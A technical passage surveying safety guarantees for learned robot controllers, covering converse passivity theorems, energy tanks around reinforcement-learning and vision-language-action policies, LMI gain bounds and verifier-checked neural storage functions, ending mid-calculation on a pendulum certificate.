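A passive robot can touch any passive object, such as a table, door or ball, without setting off an oscillation that grows for ever, because the two together are also passive. The converse passivity theorem states that, under certain conditions, a robot that is stable in contact with every passive environment must itself be passive. Khong and van der Schaft (2018), in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, conclude that making the robot passive at its contact port is the only way to guarantee stability when the environment is passive but otherwise unknown.

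Their example is a mass attached to a spring. Suppose the mass is one kilogram and its controller pushes it in the direction it is already moving, with 0.2 newtons of force for every metre per second of speed. If the spring loses enough energy as it moves, the mass settles. If the spring loses none, the swings double in size about every seven seconds. An engineer who tested the controller only with springs that lose enough energy would never see this growth.

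The published versions of the theorem differ in which robots and which environments they cover:

- Colgate and Hogan proved the first version in 1988, for linear robots with one input and one output whose behaviour does not change over time.
- Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *Converse passivity theorems*, state it for nonlinear robots as well, provided that the robot's response is bounded and does not change over time.
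- Their 2018 version is narrower. The robot must be the sum of a linear time-invariant part and a linear passive part, which may vary over time. The environments may be nonlinear, and a single gain bound must hold for all of them.
- Khong and Kao (2019), in *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints*, assume that both robot and environment are linear and time-invariant. If the robot isn't passive, they can construct an environment that destabilises it.

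The 2018 proof relies on a theorem about signals that form a vector space, which the signals of a nonlinear robot generally don't. This is probably why Khong and van der Schaft narrowed the claim. *Generalized Necessary and Sufficient Robust Boundedness Results for Feedback Systems* (2021) explains why proofs of necessity typically need linearity and time-invariance.

The versions also require different degrees of passivity. In Khong and Kao's setting, plain passivity of the robot is necessary and sufficient for stability with every environment that absorbs at least a fixed fraction of its squared input. The robot must itself absorb such a fraction for one gain bound to hold across all passive environments. A robot that absorbs more than it needs to can also remain stable with a slightly active environment. This matters because people and other robots add energy of their own, so a guarantee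 for passive environments does not cover them.

A learned policy with a tank is nonlinear, so neither the 2018 nor the 2019 version applies to it. Those versions also define passivity for a robot that starts with no energy to release, whereas a robot with a tank starts with e_0 in the tank. Until the tank runs out, an unstable robot behaves as it would without the tank. Suppose the mass in the example starts almost at rest and its lossless spring has a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. The robot is passive whether its budget is one joule or 100 joules, but the first budget limits the stretch to about 14 centimetres and the second limits it to 1.4 metres.

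### Tanks around learned policies

As far as later researchers know, Zanella and colleagues were the first to combine energy tanks with reinforcement learning during training. They also showed how to add a tank to a policy that someone else had trained. In one experiment, they downloaded a policy for a simulated seven-joint arm that had to turn a handle and open a door whose position changed between episodes.

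To set the budget, they estimated the task energy, the smallest initial budget that lets the robot finish the task without emptying the tank. They ran the policy for 100 episodes without a tank and took the most energy it used in any episode. They then applied an external force strong enough to empty a tank of that size. Without a tank, the policy's energy use kept growing as it pushed against the force, but with the tank it stopped at the budget. The proof already implies this result, so the experiment mainly shows that the method works on an existing policy without retraining.

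The second experiment used the tank during training. The task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor and hold it there. One agent trained without a tank, and the other trained with a tank whose energy budget equaled the first agent's task energy. Both agents' returns (total rewards) converged to nearly the same value, about 2,500, and both held the pendulum equally well. But during training the agent without a tank at times used almost 50 times as much energy. The agent with the tank learned more slowly because its episodes ended whenever the tank ran out, but its final policy used less energy than the budget allowed.

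Adding a tank to training can cause problems because standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything needed to predict an action's effect. With a tank, that effect also depends on how much energy is left. Zanella and colleagues suggest either including the tank level in the state or ending the episode when the tank is empty. If episodes can end early, rewards must not be negative, because otherwise an agent could increase its total reward by emptying the tank.

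In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) added a limit on how fast energy may leave the tank. Their robot arm finds its way through a maze by touch. The policy chooses each small movement and the arm's stiffness, which determines how strongly the arm pulls towards its target position. Raising the stiffness while the arm moves drains the tank. When the tank is empty, the filter stops the stiffness from rising but lets the arm keep moving, which is gentler than cutting the torque to zero.

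The experiments compared four variants: a policy trained without energy limits, the same policy with a filter that enforces the limits while it runs, a policy trained to respect the limits but run without the filter, and a policy with both the training and the filter. The filter was off during training because a filter that corrects every bad action prevents the policy from learning from the consequences. Instead, an episode ended when the policy broke a limit.

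They first tested the trained policies without the filter, using three random seeds and 100 episodes for each. Every policy had to respect the limits from its own training:

| Energy limits in training | Successes per 100 episodes | Violations in 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 ± 0 | No force violations; energy not counted |
| 4 J budget | 91.3 ± 3.9 | 26 of the budget |
| 8 J budget | 99.3 ± 0.9 | 2 of the force limit |
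| 8 J budget and 0.7 W flow limit | 62 ± 40.1 | 7 of the budget |

Training alone does not guarantee that a policy stays within its budget, as the 26 violations show. The flow limit made learning unreliable, and some seeds did far worse than others (standard deviation 40.1).

Zhang and colleagues then applied the same limits to all the policies: an energy budget of 6 joules and a flow limit of 0.5 watts. Without the filter, the policy trained without energy limits did worst because it consistently broke the flow limit. It had solved the maze every time when no energy limits applied, so its low score reflects the stricter rules. With the filter, no policy broke an energy limit, and the only remaining violations were two breaches of the force limit by the policy trained with an 8-joule budget. The policy trained without energy limits now succeeded too, but it used up its budget fastest. Energy-aware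 training therefore still helps when a filter enforces the limits, because it leaves the policy more energy for a longer maze.

Each policy had three trials on a real Franka Panda arm. The policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all three, while the policy trained without them failed once by pressing too hard at a turn. This is very little evidence, because a policy that succeeds only two times in three would still succeed in three trials in a row about 30% of the time.

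Tanks can also work with much larger models. *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) puts one around a vision-language-action model, a seven-billion-parameter network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The model only proposes how heavy, damped and stiff the arm should feel, and a separate program adjusts the proposal before the arm uses it. The paper's proof holds for any source of proposals, provided that the arm's displacement and speed stay within preset bounds. In 1,000 tests with adversarial proposals, the adjusted settings never broke the passivity condition, whereas 50.5% of the unadjusted ones did. On a real robot, the system inserted a connector in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 18 of 30 for a controller with an ordinary energy tank.

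### Budget, power and force

A robot with an energy budget of a million joules is passive, but that guarantee is too weak to be useful. Zanella and colleagues call such a design naive because the energy tank has no effect until it runs out. Even small budgets allow fast movements. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* calculates that one joule can accelerate an arm with an effective mass of five kilograms to more than 0.6 metres per second. With 1,000 joules, the same arm could reach 20 metres per second.

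The task-energy estimate responds to this objection. If the designer sets the budget just above what the task needs, the tank holds little spare energy, and an empty tank is a sign that something has gone wrong. But the largest value in 100 episodes isn't an upper bound. If the episodes are independent and conditions stay the same, the next one has about a 1% chance of needing more, in which case the tank would interrupt a normal run. The estimate also depends on the policy, so retraining requires a new estimate.

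Learned predictors might estimate the mechanical work in new tasks. *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tests one that predicts the work of each action in 12 simulated tasks, such as closing a jar and turning a tap. Its error averages 7%, ranging from about 2% for pushing buttons to almost 15% for putting a shape in a sorter. An energy budget needs a margin for the worst error, which may be much larger than the average.

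A more serious problem is that the task may need more energy than is safe. The errors in that paper imply that an average action takes between 11 and 61 joules, depending on the task. The middle of that range is enough to accelerate the five-kilogram arm to well over three metres per second. A designer can instead set the budget according to the harm it must prevent. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) uses a tank to cap the arm's kinetic energy at a limit from a technical specification for robots that work beside people. This gives the budget a clear meaning, but the robot can't do tasks that need more energy than the cap allows.

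Califano and colleagues use a supervisor, a higher-level program, to decide when to refill the tank and to supply energy as the task requires. Walking, for example, needs energy continuously, so any fixed budget will eventually run out. If the supervisor grants every request, there is no limit on the total energy the policy can inject.

Limiting total energy doesn't limit power, the rate at which energy flows. A tank can release one joule over a second, at one watt, or in a millisecond, at 1,000 watts. Califano and colleagues warn that a full tank can empty in a short burst. A flow limit protects against such sudden releases. It isn't needed for passivity, because the proof above shows that the energy budget is enough, although Zhang and colleagues argue that passivity requires a flow limit.

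In *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025) also limit both energy and power. Their software scales down each command to stay within the power limit and the energy left in the tank. In a real maze, their robot still exceeded the power limit 2.3% of the time, possibly because the software calculates power from the commanded force, whereas the test used the force estimated at the wrist. They add that a fixed budget can be too conservative and restrict performance.

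Neither limit controls force when nothing moves. Power is force times velocity, so a robot that presses on an immovable object uses no energy from the tank, however hard it presses. If it pins someone's hand against a table with 500 newtons and the hand gives way by two millimetres, the robot uses one joule. Designers therefore add separate force limits. Cao and colleagues slow the arm when the sideways force reaches 15 newtons and stop it at 25. In their 192 simulated connector trials, the arm never broke the passivity condition, but about nine trials exceeded the limits on force or torque.

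Passivity and safety are therefore different properties. Califano and colleagues point out that safety depends on the task and its hazards and has no general mathematical definition. They also criticise designs in which a safety rule makes the controller non-passive and a tank then makes it passive again, because it isn't clear what the tank adds if the controller was already safe. They suggest using tanks mainly to observe energy and power, and choosing the controller's behaviour to suit the task.

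### Energy already stored in the surroundings

Limits on energy, power and force don't solve the problem of the vase on its shelf, which a slight nudge can bring down. The stored energy can also be far larger than a vase's. Suppose a tonne of water stands ten metres above a workshop, and a robot can open the sluice gate with one joule of work. The water then releases

1,000 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 10 m = 98,000 joules

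The tank records one joule, and the bound from formulation B still holds, because the 98,000 joules were already part of S(x_0).

An engineer could include in the limit the environment's available storage, which is the most energy that anyone can extract from it. This would correct the total only if the engineer calculated the storage at the right port. The robot can extract almost none of the water's energy through the handle of the gate; the 98,000 joules come out where the water enters the workshop. Counting them requires knowing about the water and where it would go, which gives up the tank's main advantage of needing no model of the surroundings.

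The corrected total also barely depends on the robot's energy budget. It is 98,001 joules with a one-joule budget and 98,000.1 joules with a budget of a tenth of a joule, even though the smaller budget could keep the gate from opening at all.

The designer could instead set the budget below the energy needed to open the gate. That would work for a heavy gate, though two robots with separate budgets might still open it together. But if a switch opens the gate electrically, pressing it can take only a few thousandths of a joule, and a robot with a budget that small could do almost nothing else. The designer would then have to keep the robot's hand away from the switch, for example with a barrier function, which some roboticists already combine with energy tanks.

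## Proving a gain bound with matrix inequalities

A gain bound from the robot's actions to the water level in the workshop would have to be enormous, which would reveal the danger that an energy tank misses. One line of algebra proved a gain bound for the heated room, but a neural network contains many nonlinear functions, so engineers replace each with a simple inequality and use a solver for the algebra.

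### One inequality for each neuron

Junnarkar and colleagues (2024) separate a network's activation functions from its weighted sums. The weighted sums are linear, so the method combines them with the linear part of the plant into one system. Each activation function turns a single number v into another number w. For example, ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

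Since w lies between 0 and v, the curve on a graph stays inside the wedge between the horizontal axis and the line w = v, which engineers call a sector. A quadratic constraint expresses the same fact:

w(v − w) ≥ 0

The proof uses this inequality and ignores the exact shape of the curve.

Suppose the room's thermostat contains one neuron. Its input is the room's deviation x. Its output w equals x while the room is within five degrees of normal and stays at 5 or −5 beyond that. The heater applies u = −0.1w, so its correction never exceeds half a degree an hour. To prove a gain bound γ with the storage function S = px², it is enough to find a number λ ≥ 0 for which

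p(0.9x − 0.1w + 0.1d)² − px² + λw(x − w) ≤ γ²d² − x²

holds for all x, w and d, including combinations that the neuron could never produce. For the real neuron λw(x − w) is never negative, so the inequality stays true without it, and what remains is the dissipation inequality. The values γ = 1, p = 10 and λ = 2 work, because the right side minus the left side is

0.9(x − d)² − 0.2(x − d)w + 1.9w²

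which is never negative.

The same method works for the plant. A pendulum's equation contains the sine of its angle, and sin(v) lies between 0 and v when the angle is between −180 and 180 degrees. If part of the plant is unknown, the engineer can assume a limit on its size, such as |w| ≤ 0.1|v|, which is also a quadratic constraint. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) lists motor limits, time delays and unmodeled dynamics among the things such constraints can describe. Some of these constraints apply to a running total over time rather than at each moment.

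### The matrix condition

Junnarkar and colleagues work in continuous time, so the rate of change ẋ takes the place of the next state. The joined system is

ẋ = Ax + B_w w + B_d d

v = C_v x + D_vw w + D_vd d

e = C_e x + D_ew w + D_ed d

Here x lists the states of the plant together with the controller's memory, and v and w list the inputs and outputs of all the nonlinear or unknown parts. The matrices A, B, C and D follow from the plant's equations and the network's weights. The storage function is S(x) = xᵀPx, where the symmetric matrix P plays the part of the number p in the room. The system is dissipative if

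```
[ AᵀP + PA   PB_w   PB_d ]
[ B_wᵀP      0      0    ]  +  GᵀMG  −  HᵀXH   ⪯  0
[ B_dᵀP      0      0    ]
```

The sign ⪯ 0 means that multiplying the whole matrix on both sides by any list (x, w, d) gives a number that is zero or negative. Each of the three terms then has a meaning:

- The first matrix gives the rate at which storage changes. The block AᵀP + PA is the contribution of the linear system's own motion, PB_w that of the nonlinear and unknown parts, and PB_d that of the disturbance.
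- G converts (x, w, d) into (v, w), and M contains the quadratic constraints. For activation functions, this term equals twice the sum of Λ_i w_i(v_i − w_i), where each Λ_i ≥ 0 does the job of λ in the room. It is never negative for the real network.
- H converts (x, w, d) into (d, e), and X contains the supply rate. For a gain bound, the term HᵀXH equals γ²|d|² − |e|².

Storage growth plus something nonnegative is therefore at most the supply. Adding this up over time gives the dissipation inequality.

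If the network's weights are fixed, the matrix depends linearly on the unknowns P, the Λ_i and γ², so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). The set of solutions to an LMI is convex, so standard solvers can find a solution if one exists, within numerical precision, and can also look for the smallest γ.

The baseline copy of the environment in formulation C roughly doubles the plant's part of the state. Any unknown part of the environment also appears twice. If the proof treats the two appearances as unrelated, it must allow for differences between the copies that the policy did not cause.

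Constraints on differences avoid this. If a function's slope is always between 0 and 1, the difference between two outputs lies between zero and the difference between their inputs. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to bound how far apart two runs of the same closed loop can drift when their disturbances differ. If the neural network in the loop is a learned model of the environment, and d is the policy's action, the paper's theorem gives the incremental version of formulation A for that model, although the theorem itself doesn't compare a policy with a baseline.

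### Training with a projection step

During training the weights are unknown too. The matrix A contains weights, so PA multiplies one unknown by another and the condition is no longer linear. Junnarkar and colleagues restore linearity by a change of variables, for controllers with as many memory states as the plant has states. They then alternate between improving the reward and repairing the certificate:

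1. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the reward.
2. With the new weights fixed, a solver looks for P and Λ that satisfy the matrix condition. If it finds them, training goes back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, the software translates the weights into the new variables and finds the nearest point that satisfies the linear condition. This point supplies P and Λ for some certified controller nearby.
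4. The software keeps this P and Λ fixed, which makes the condition linear in the weights. It then moves the weights from step 1 by the smallest amount that satisfies the condition, and training continues.

Step 3 yields a certified controller, but step 4 finds one closer to the controller that reinforcement learning produced. In practice, step 3 accepts a point slightly farther away than the nearest one, because the exact optimum can make later calculations very sensitive to rounding errors.

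The reward can come from a detailed simulator or even the real machine, but the proof always refers to a simpler design model. Designers can also skip steps 2 to 4 in some rounds, as long as they do them once more before anyone uses the controller.

### A pendulum and a flexible rod

Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated machines. The first was an inverted pendulum, half a metre long, with a motor at its base. The reward penalised only the squared torque, and if the pendulum fell over, the episode ended early with no further penalty. The best strategy under this reward was therefore to apply no torque and let the pendulum fall, and two neural networks trained without constraints learned to do this. The requirement to keep the pendulum upright came from the certificate.

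When the supply rate is zero, any controller that satisfies the matrix condition stabilises the pendulum. The certified neural controller, which had 16 activation functions, had about a tenth of the cost of a certified linear controller, although it took longer to bring the pendulum upright. Its cost was close to that of the unconstrained networks. The sine constraint fails beyond 180 degrees, so the certificate covers only motions within that range.

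The second machine was a cart carrying an upright, metre-long flexible rod with a small mass on top. The design model treated the rod as rigid and added an unknown part with a gain of at most 0.1, a limit chosen so that the model covered the flexible rod. The certificate bounds the gain from a disturbing force d on the cart to the cart's position and velocity, e. Its supply rate is 0.99|d|² − |e|², so the gain bound γ is about 0.995.

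The certified neural controller earned much more reward than the linear controller with the same guarantee, and nearly as much as an unconstrained network of the same type. A conventional unconstrained network earned even more. But neither unconstrained network stabilised the cart, because the reward favoured small forces so heavily.

A fifth controller was trained with a penalty for violating the matrix condition instead of the projection, so its training didn't need the solver. It did about as well as the projected controller on the pendulum but earned only about a quarter as much reward on the rod. Smaller penalties raised the reward on the rod, but the resulting controller failed the check. As with impact penalties, the designer has to find a suitable weight, and none of the weights tried on the rod gave both a high reward and a certificate.

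The results come from three training runs per controller on small systems. The proof assumes that the controller acts continuously, but the simulated controller updated its action every hundredth or thousandth of a second. Junnarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore does not strictly carry over to the simulation.

The average cost of the pendulum controllers rose with network size, from 0.00 with 8 activation functions to 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible cost. A larger network can reproduce the behavior of a smaller one, so the increase must come from the training, which became unstable. The computation the solver needs for the projections grows with the sixth power of the number of plant states plus activation functions, so doubling both numbers multiplies it by 64.

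Wang and colleagues reduce the size of the matrix when the network is already trained. The full condition has a row for every neuron, plus m rows for the plant and its inputs. Their reduced condition keeps only the last two layers in the matrix and handles the earlier ones in a separate, less demanding calculation. The test that needs the least computation summarises the whole network by its Lipschitz bound, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For ten layers of 100 neurons and m = 20, the full matrix has 1,020 rows, the reduced one has 220 and the Lipschitz one has 120. The reduced condition keeps more information about how the network and plant interact than the Lipschitz bound does, but it may still reject loops that the full condition would accept.

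### Controllers bounded by construction

A designer can avoid repairing the weights after each update by choosing a formula that produces only acceptable weights. For a thermostat u = −kx, setting k = 0.1 × tanh(θ) keeps the controller's gain below 0.1 for every value of θ. Training can then adjust θ freely, without a solver or projection.

Revay, Wang and Manchester's recurrent equilibrium networks extend this idea to neural networks with memory. They have the same form as the controllers in the projection method, a linear system joined to activation functions. The matrix inequality holds automatically because the formulas rely on facts such as XᵀX having no negative eigenvalues, whatever numbers X contains. The networks run slowly because the software has to solve an equation for the activation functions at every time step.

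Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, remove that equation by replacing the activation functions with an ordinary multi-layer network whose Lipschitz bound is 1. Designs for such networks already existed. In five tasks, their models ran 14 to 46 times faster than recurrent equilibrium networks of similar size, with similar accuracy in most of them. The largest models they describe had about 130,000 parameters. However, the experiments used versions that only guarantee stability, meaning that the network gradually forgets its starting state. They give a formula for the gain-bounded version but warn that it may be less expressive when the bound is tight.

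*L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) does the same for state-space models, which stack linear systems with simple nonlinear functions between them. Each layer adds its input to the output of a branch with a known gain g, so the layer's gain is at most g + 1. The product of these layer bounds is a bound on the gain of the whole stack, and the last step scales the output down to meet the required total. For example, with three layers and g = 1 in each, the stack's gain is at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the last step must compensate for that factor.

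This arithmetic may leave much of the allowed gain unused, and so may the formula for each linear part. Massai and colleagues compared two such formulas by training linear models to imitate a system with a gain of 3. The first formula can represent almost every linear system within the bound, as long as there are equal numbers of inputs, outputs and states. Models using it reached a gain of 3 once the allowed bound was somewhat above 3. The second is faster on long sequences but can represent fewer systems, and models using it stayed well below a gain of 3 even when the bound was 12. In complete models of about 1,400 parameters, trained to predict the water level in a pair of tanks, the first formula gave a test error of 0.316 after 83 seconds of training, and the second gave 0.430 after 13 seconds.

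### What the controller's own bound leaves open

A gain bound on the controller limits the size of its actions relative to its observations, but not the effects of those actions. For example, a policy with a tiny gain can still open a sluice gate by pressing a switch.

Any conclusion about the closed loop also requires a gain bound for the plant. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if the product of the two gains is less than one. If the product is at most one half and the plant's bound is incremental, the policy can't change the observed output by more than outside events would have moved it without the policy.

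The theorem is conservative because it doesn't account for the direction of the controller's action. The room's original thermostat, u = −0.1x, has a gain of 0.1. The room has a gain of 10 from heater to temperature, since a steady correction of one degree an hour eventually warms it by ten degrees. The product is exactly one, so the theorem does not apply, even though the thermostat works. A thermostat with the sign reversed, u = +0.1x, can't be distinguished from the original by any bound on gain alone, because its gain is the same, but with it the room never recovers from a deviation.

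In *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026), Zakwan, Massai and colleagues use the small-gain theorem to train a controller for four simulated wheeled robots. They report a gain of 18.573 for the robots and therefore limit the controller's gain to just under 1/18.573, or about 0.054. The robots reached their goals without hitting obstacles or one another. But the stability guarantee is doubtful, because in the printed equations each robot's new position is its old position plus the distance driven. A brief drive therefore displaces the robot permanently, so no finite gain exists. The reported gain could hold only if something outside those equations, such as an inner controller, brought the robots back.

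Zakwan and colleagues note that bounding a nonlinear plant's gain can be difficult, and that simulations typically give only lower estimates. The same difficulty arises with an impact limit, because the designer can choose the policy's gain but not the environment's.

### Safe controllers that fail the test

The sector constraint allows many functions besides the one in the network, and the proof has to hold for all of them. The 2020 paper on quadratic constraints describes the behaviours of the constrained system as "covering" those of the real one. A bound that holds for the larger set therefore holds for the network too, but it may be much looser than necessary.

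Suppose a network computes the thermostat's action with two ReLU neurons, w₁ = ReLU(x) and w₂ = ReLU(−x), and applies u = −0.1(w₁ − w₂). The difference w₁ − w₂ always equals x, so this network is equivalent to the original thermostat, and its true gain bound is 0.5. The sector constraint, however, also allows both neurons to output zero all the time. The heater would then stay at its usual setting, and the gain would be 1. A proof based only on the sectors therefore cannot establish a bound below 1, even though the true bound is 0.5. Adding the fact that a ReLU's output is never below zero or below its input would rule out this case, but it would make the search more complicated.

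A failed search can therefore mean several things. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) cites a theorem about linear plants with neural networks in the loop. Under this theorem, if the LMI for stability has no solution, some function in the permitted class destabilises the system, so the failure is not just a limitation of the solver. But the network may never compute that function, as in the stuck heater example.

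Restricting the proof to a smaller set of states can tighten the gain bound. The thermostat with one neuron has a bound of 1 if the room may be at any temperature, because the heater's half-degree correction is negligible in extreme cold. If the room stays within ten degrees of normal, w lies between x/2 and x, and the bound falls to 0.67. Within five degrees, w equals x, and the bound returns to the original 0.5. But this tighter bound covers outdoor deviations of only up to 10 degrees, compared with 15 for the bound of 0.67.

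The quadratic storage function is also restrictive because the region xᵀPx ≤ c is always an ellipse or ellipsoid, while the true safe region may have a quite different shape. In one 2026 experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues trained the storage function along with the controller and checked the result by search. This certified a region with 78 times the volume of the one certified with the LMI.

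## Learning the storage function and checking it by search

When a neural network represents the storage function S, the certified region can take almost any shape, but solvers for matrix inequalities can no longer find S. Engineers train S, often together with the controller, and then check the dissipation inequality over the whole set of states. The check doesn't depend on how S was found, so poor training can waste time but can't produce a false certificate.

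### Counterexamples as training data

Most of these methods follow a pattern that Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, used to train a controller and a Lyapunov function together:

1. A learner adjusts the weights to reduce violations of the required inequality at a list of sample states.
2. A verifier searches the whole set for a state where the inequality still fails.
3. If the verifier finds such a counterexample, the software adds it to the list and returns to step 1.
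4. If the verifier is sound, meaning that it never overlooks a violation, and it finds none, the inequality holds everywhere in the set.

The heated room needs only a few rounds. With the original thermostat, x_{k+1} = 0.8x_k + 0.1d_k. Suppose the learner must find a storage function S(x) = px² that certifies γ = 1 for indoor deviations of up to five degrees and outdoor deviations of up to ten. It starts with p = 2, and the verifier returns the counterexample x = 5, d = 0. The supply there is −25, so S must fall by at least 25, but it falls by only 18, from 50 to 32. The learner raises p to 2.8, which is just enough for that state. The next search returns x = 5, d = 1, where S must fall by at least 24 but falls by only 22.9. With p = 4, the search finds no violation, and the certificate is complete.

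The loop may never finish with neural networks. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart. Training on counterexamples alone never produced a controller that passed even their simulation tests. Using only a first stage that estimates the region from which the pole recovers produced controllers that passed the simulation tests in every run, but none passed the verifier. Running this first stage and then training on counterexamples produced controllers that passed the verifier in every run.

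Another remedy is to train on the verifier's calculations. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by which the inequality holds, and training raises that bound. For a simulated quadrotor, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

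### Two kinds of verifier

A satisfiability solver checks whether any state and disturbance make S grow by more than the supply. Chang and colleagues used dReal, which either reports that no such pair exists or returns a point that violates a slightly tightened version of the inequality. The first result is always correct, and *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) explains that the soundness of the whole loop depends on this. A returned point may be a false alarm, but it does no harm as an extra training sample.

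False alarms are unavoidable at the resting point. Both sides of the inequality are zero there, so even the slightest tightening makes it fail, as *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) points out. Chang and colleagues therefore exclude a tiny ball around that point from the search.

The other kind of verifier calculates bounds and splits the set wherever they are too loose. The best-known example is α,β-CROWN, the subject of the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues. Let F be the supply minus the growth of S, so that the dissipation inequality holds wherever F is at least zero. The software then works as follows:

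1. It breaks F down into elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs.
2. For each nonlinear operation it finds a linear function that is never above the true value and another that is never below it, over the current range of inputs.
3. Working backwards from F, it combines these into one linear function of the state and disturbance that is never above F.
4. A linear function on a box is lowest at a corner, so its minimum is easy to calculate. If the minimum is positive, F is positive throughout the box.
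5. Otherwise the software cuts the box in two and tries again. The linear bounds usually fit more closely on the smaller boxes.

A graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, while a separate search uses gradient descent on F to look for counterexamples. If time runs out with some boxes unresolved, the result is "unknown".

Splitting helps with the thermostat that has two ReLU neurons, w₁ = ReLU(x) and w₂ = ReLU(−x), for which sector constraints could not prove a gain below 1. With x between −5 and 5, one choice of linear bounds places w₁ − w₂, whose true value is x, between x − 2.5 and x + 2.5. Splitting the range at zero makes these bounds exact, because in each half one neuron is on and the other is off. A search can then certify any gain above the true value of 0.5, except in the small ball around the resting point. At a gain of 0.5, F is zero along the line x = 0.5d,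 so its minimum never becomes positive and the splitting would never end.

Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two verifiers on the same controllers. dReal took about 25 minutes to prove that a pendulum returns to its resting point, while α,β-CROWN took less than four seconds. For the cart with the pole, dReal returned no answer and α,β-CROWN took 21 hours. Large networks are also a problem for dReal. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (2023) reports that the task had to be simplified because the solver limits the number of parameters.

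All of this assumes that the verifier's code is correct. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first among seven tools. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. But the right answers to most problems are unknown in advance, so the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. An error in the code would be especially harmful if training also used the verifier's bounds, because training would then favour controllers that score better because of the error.

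### A certified region for a pendulum

In the 2026 method of Junnarkar and colleagues, the storage function has two uses. It appears in the dissipation inequality, and it also defines the certified region, which consists of all states with S(x) ≤ ρ for some level ρ. Write x⁺ for the next state. For every state in the region, every disturbance up to a set size and every permitted behaviour of the unknown parts, the verifier must establish that

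S(x⁺) ≤ ρ

S(x⁺) − S(x) ≤ s(d, e)

The first line makes the region forward invariant, and the second is the one-step dissipation inequality. Quadratic constraints describe only the unknown parts, while the sine in the pendulum's equation, the motor's torque limit and the ReLUs are used directly. Because α,β-CROWN searches boxes, the software puts a box around the region, and α,β-CROWN tries to prove that each point in the box either lies outside the region or satisfies both conditions.

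The storage function has the form

S(x) = xᵀPx · (1 + a · tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0)))

where ψ is a neural network and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, S always lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times xᵀPx. It is therefore zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights of ψ, and the verifier doesn't have to check this. Training starts from a matrix P that the LMI method supplies, with the last layer of ψ set to zero, so at first S is the old quadratic function.

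Each round of training uses random points from a box and points that a gradient search has moved towards the worst violations. Random points alone may miss violations confined to a thin sliver of the box. Another term in the training objective rewards a larger region. When the gradient search has found no violations for several rounds, the software simulates the pendulum from a wider range of starting states and enlarges the box to include the trajectories that return to rest.

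After training, the weights stay fixed and the software searches by bisection for the largest level ρ it can certify. Before running the slower verifier, it uses a quick gradient search to reject levels that clearly fail.

As in the 2024 experiments, the test system was an inverted pendulum, here with a motor just strong enough to hold it horizontal. The controller had eight ReLUs and two memory states. In the first experiment, a disturbance of up to a tenth of the motor's maximum torque acted on the pendulum, and the certificate bounded the gain from this disturbance to the angle and angular velocity. The second experiment had no disturbance, but the torque could differ from the controller's command by up to a quarter, and the certificate established stability. The areas are in radians times radians per second:

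| Certificate | Area, gain bound | Total time | Area, uncertain torque | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| Same controller and S, checked with α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| S trained, controller fixed | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| S and controller trained | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

Training accounts for only a small part of the 78-fold increase over the LMI region in the gain experiment. Checking the same controller and storage function by search made the region 51 times larger, and training then enlarged it by about half. The LMI baseline was also at a disadvantage because its storage function came from a design that ignored the torque limit, and the baseline calculation kept that function fixed. A matrix search that could choose a new P might have certified a larger region.

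The areas also make all four methods look slightly better than they are, because an angle and velocity count as certified if the state is in the region for at least one setting of the controller's memory. The certified region may be smaller if the controller starts with its memory at zero.

For the final controller, the gradient search found no violations up to an area of 13.1, while the verifier could prove only 12.5. The remaining 0.6 may be safe, since the verifier's bounds are looser for the trained storage function than for the quadratic one. Before training, both areas were about 8.2. The gap between tests and proofs can be much larger for larger systems. In their 2025 experiments on a quadrotor with 12 state variables, Li and colleagues simulated more than a million trajectories. All of them converged, but a longer gradient search could often still find states that violated the proposed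 certificate.

Junnarkar and colleagues also exclude a small ball from the search, with a radius of about 0.03 in the combined space of states and disturbances. S could grow by slightly more than the supply at each step inside this ball, and these excesses might add up over a long run. A complete proof would need a separate argument for the ball, perhaps a matrix inequality for the linearised pendulum.

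### What a gain of 100 allows

The gain bound in the first experiment is γ = 100, and the disturbance never exceeds 0.075 newton-metres. Over K steps, the certificate therefore gives

Σ |e_k|² ≤ 100² × 0.075² × K + starting term = 56.25K + starting term

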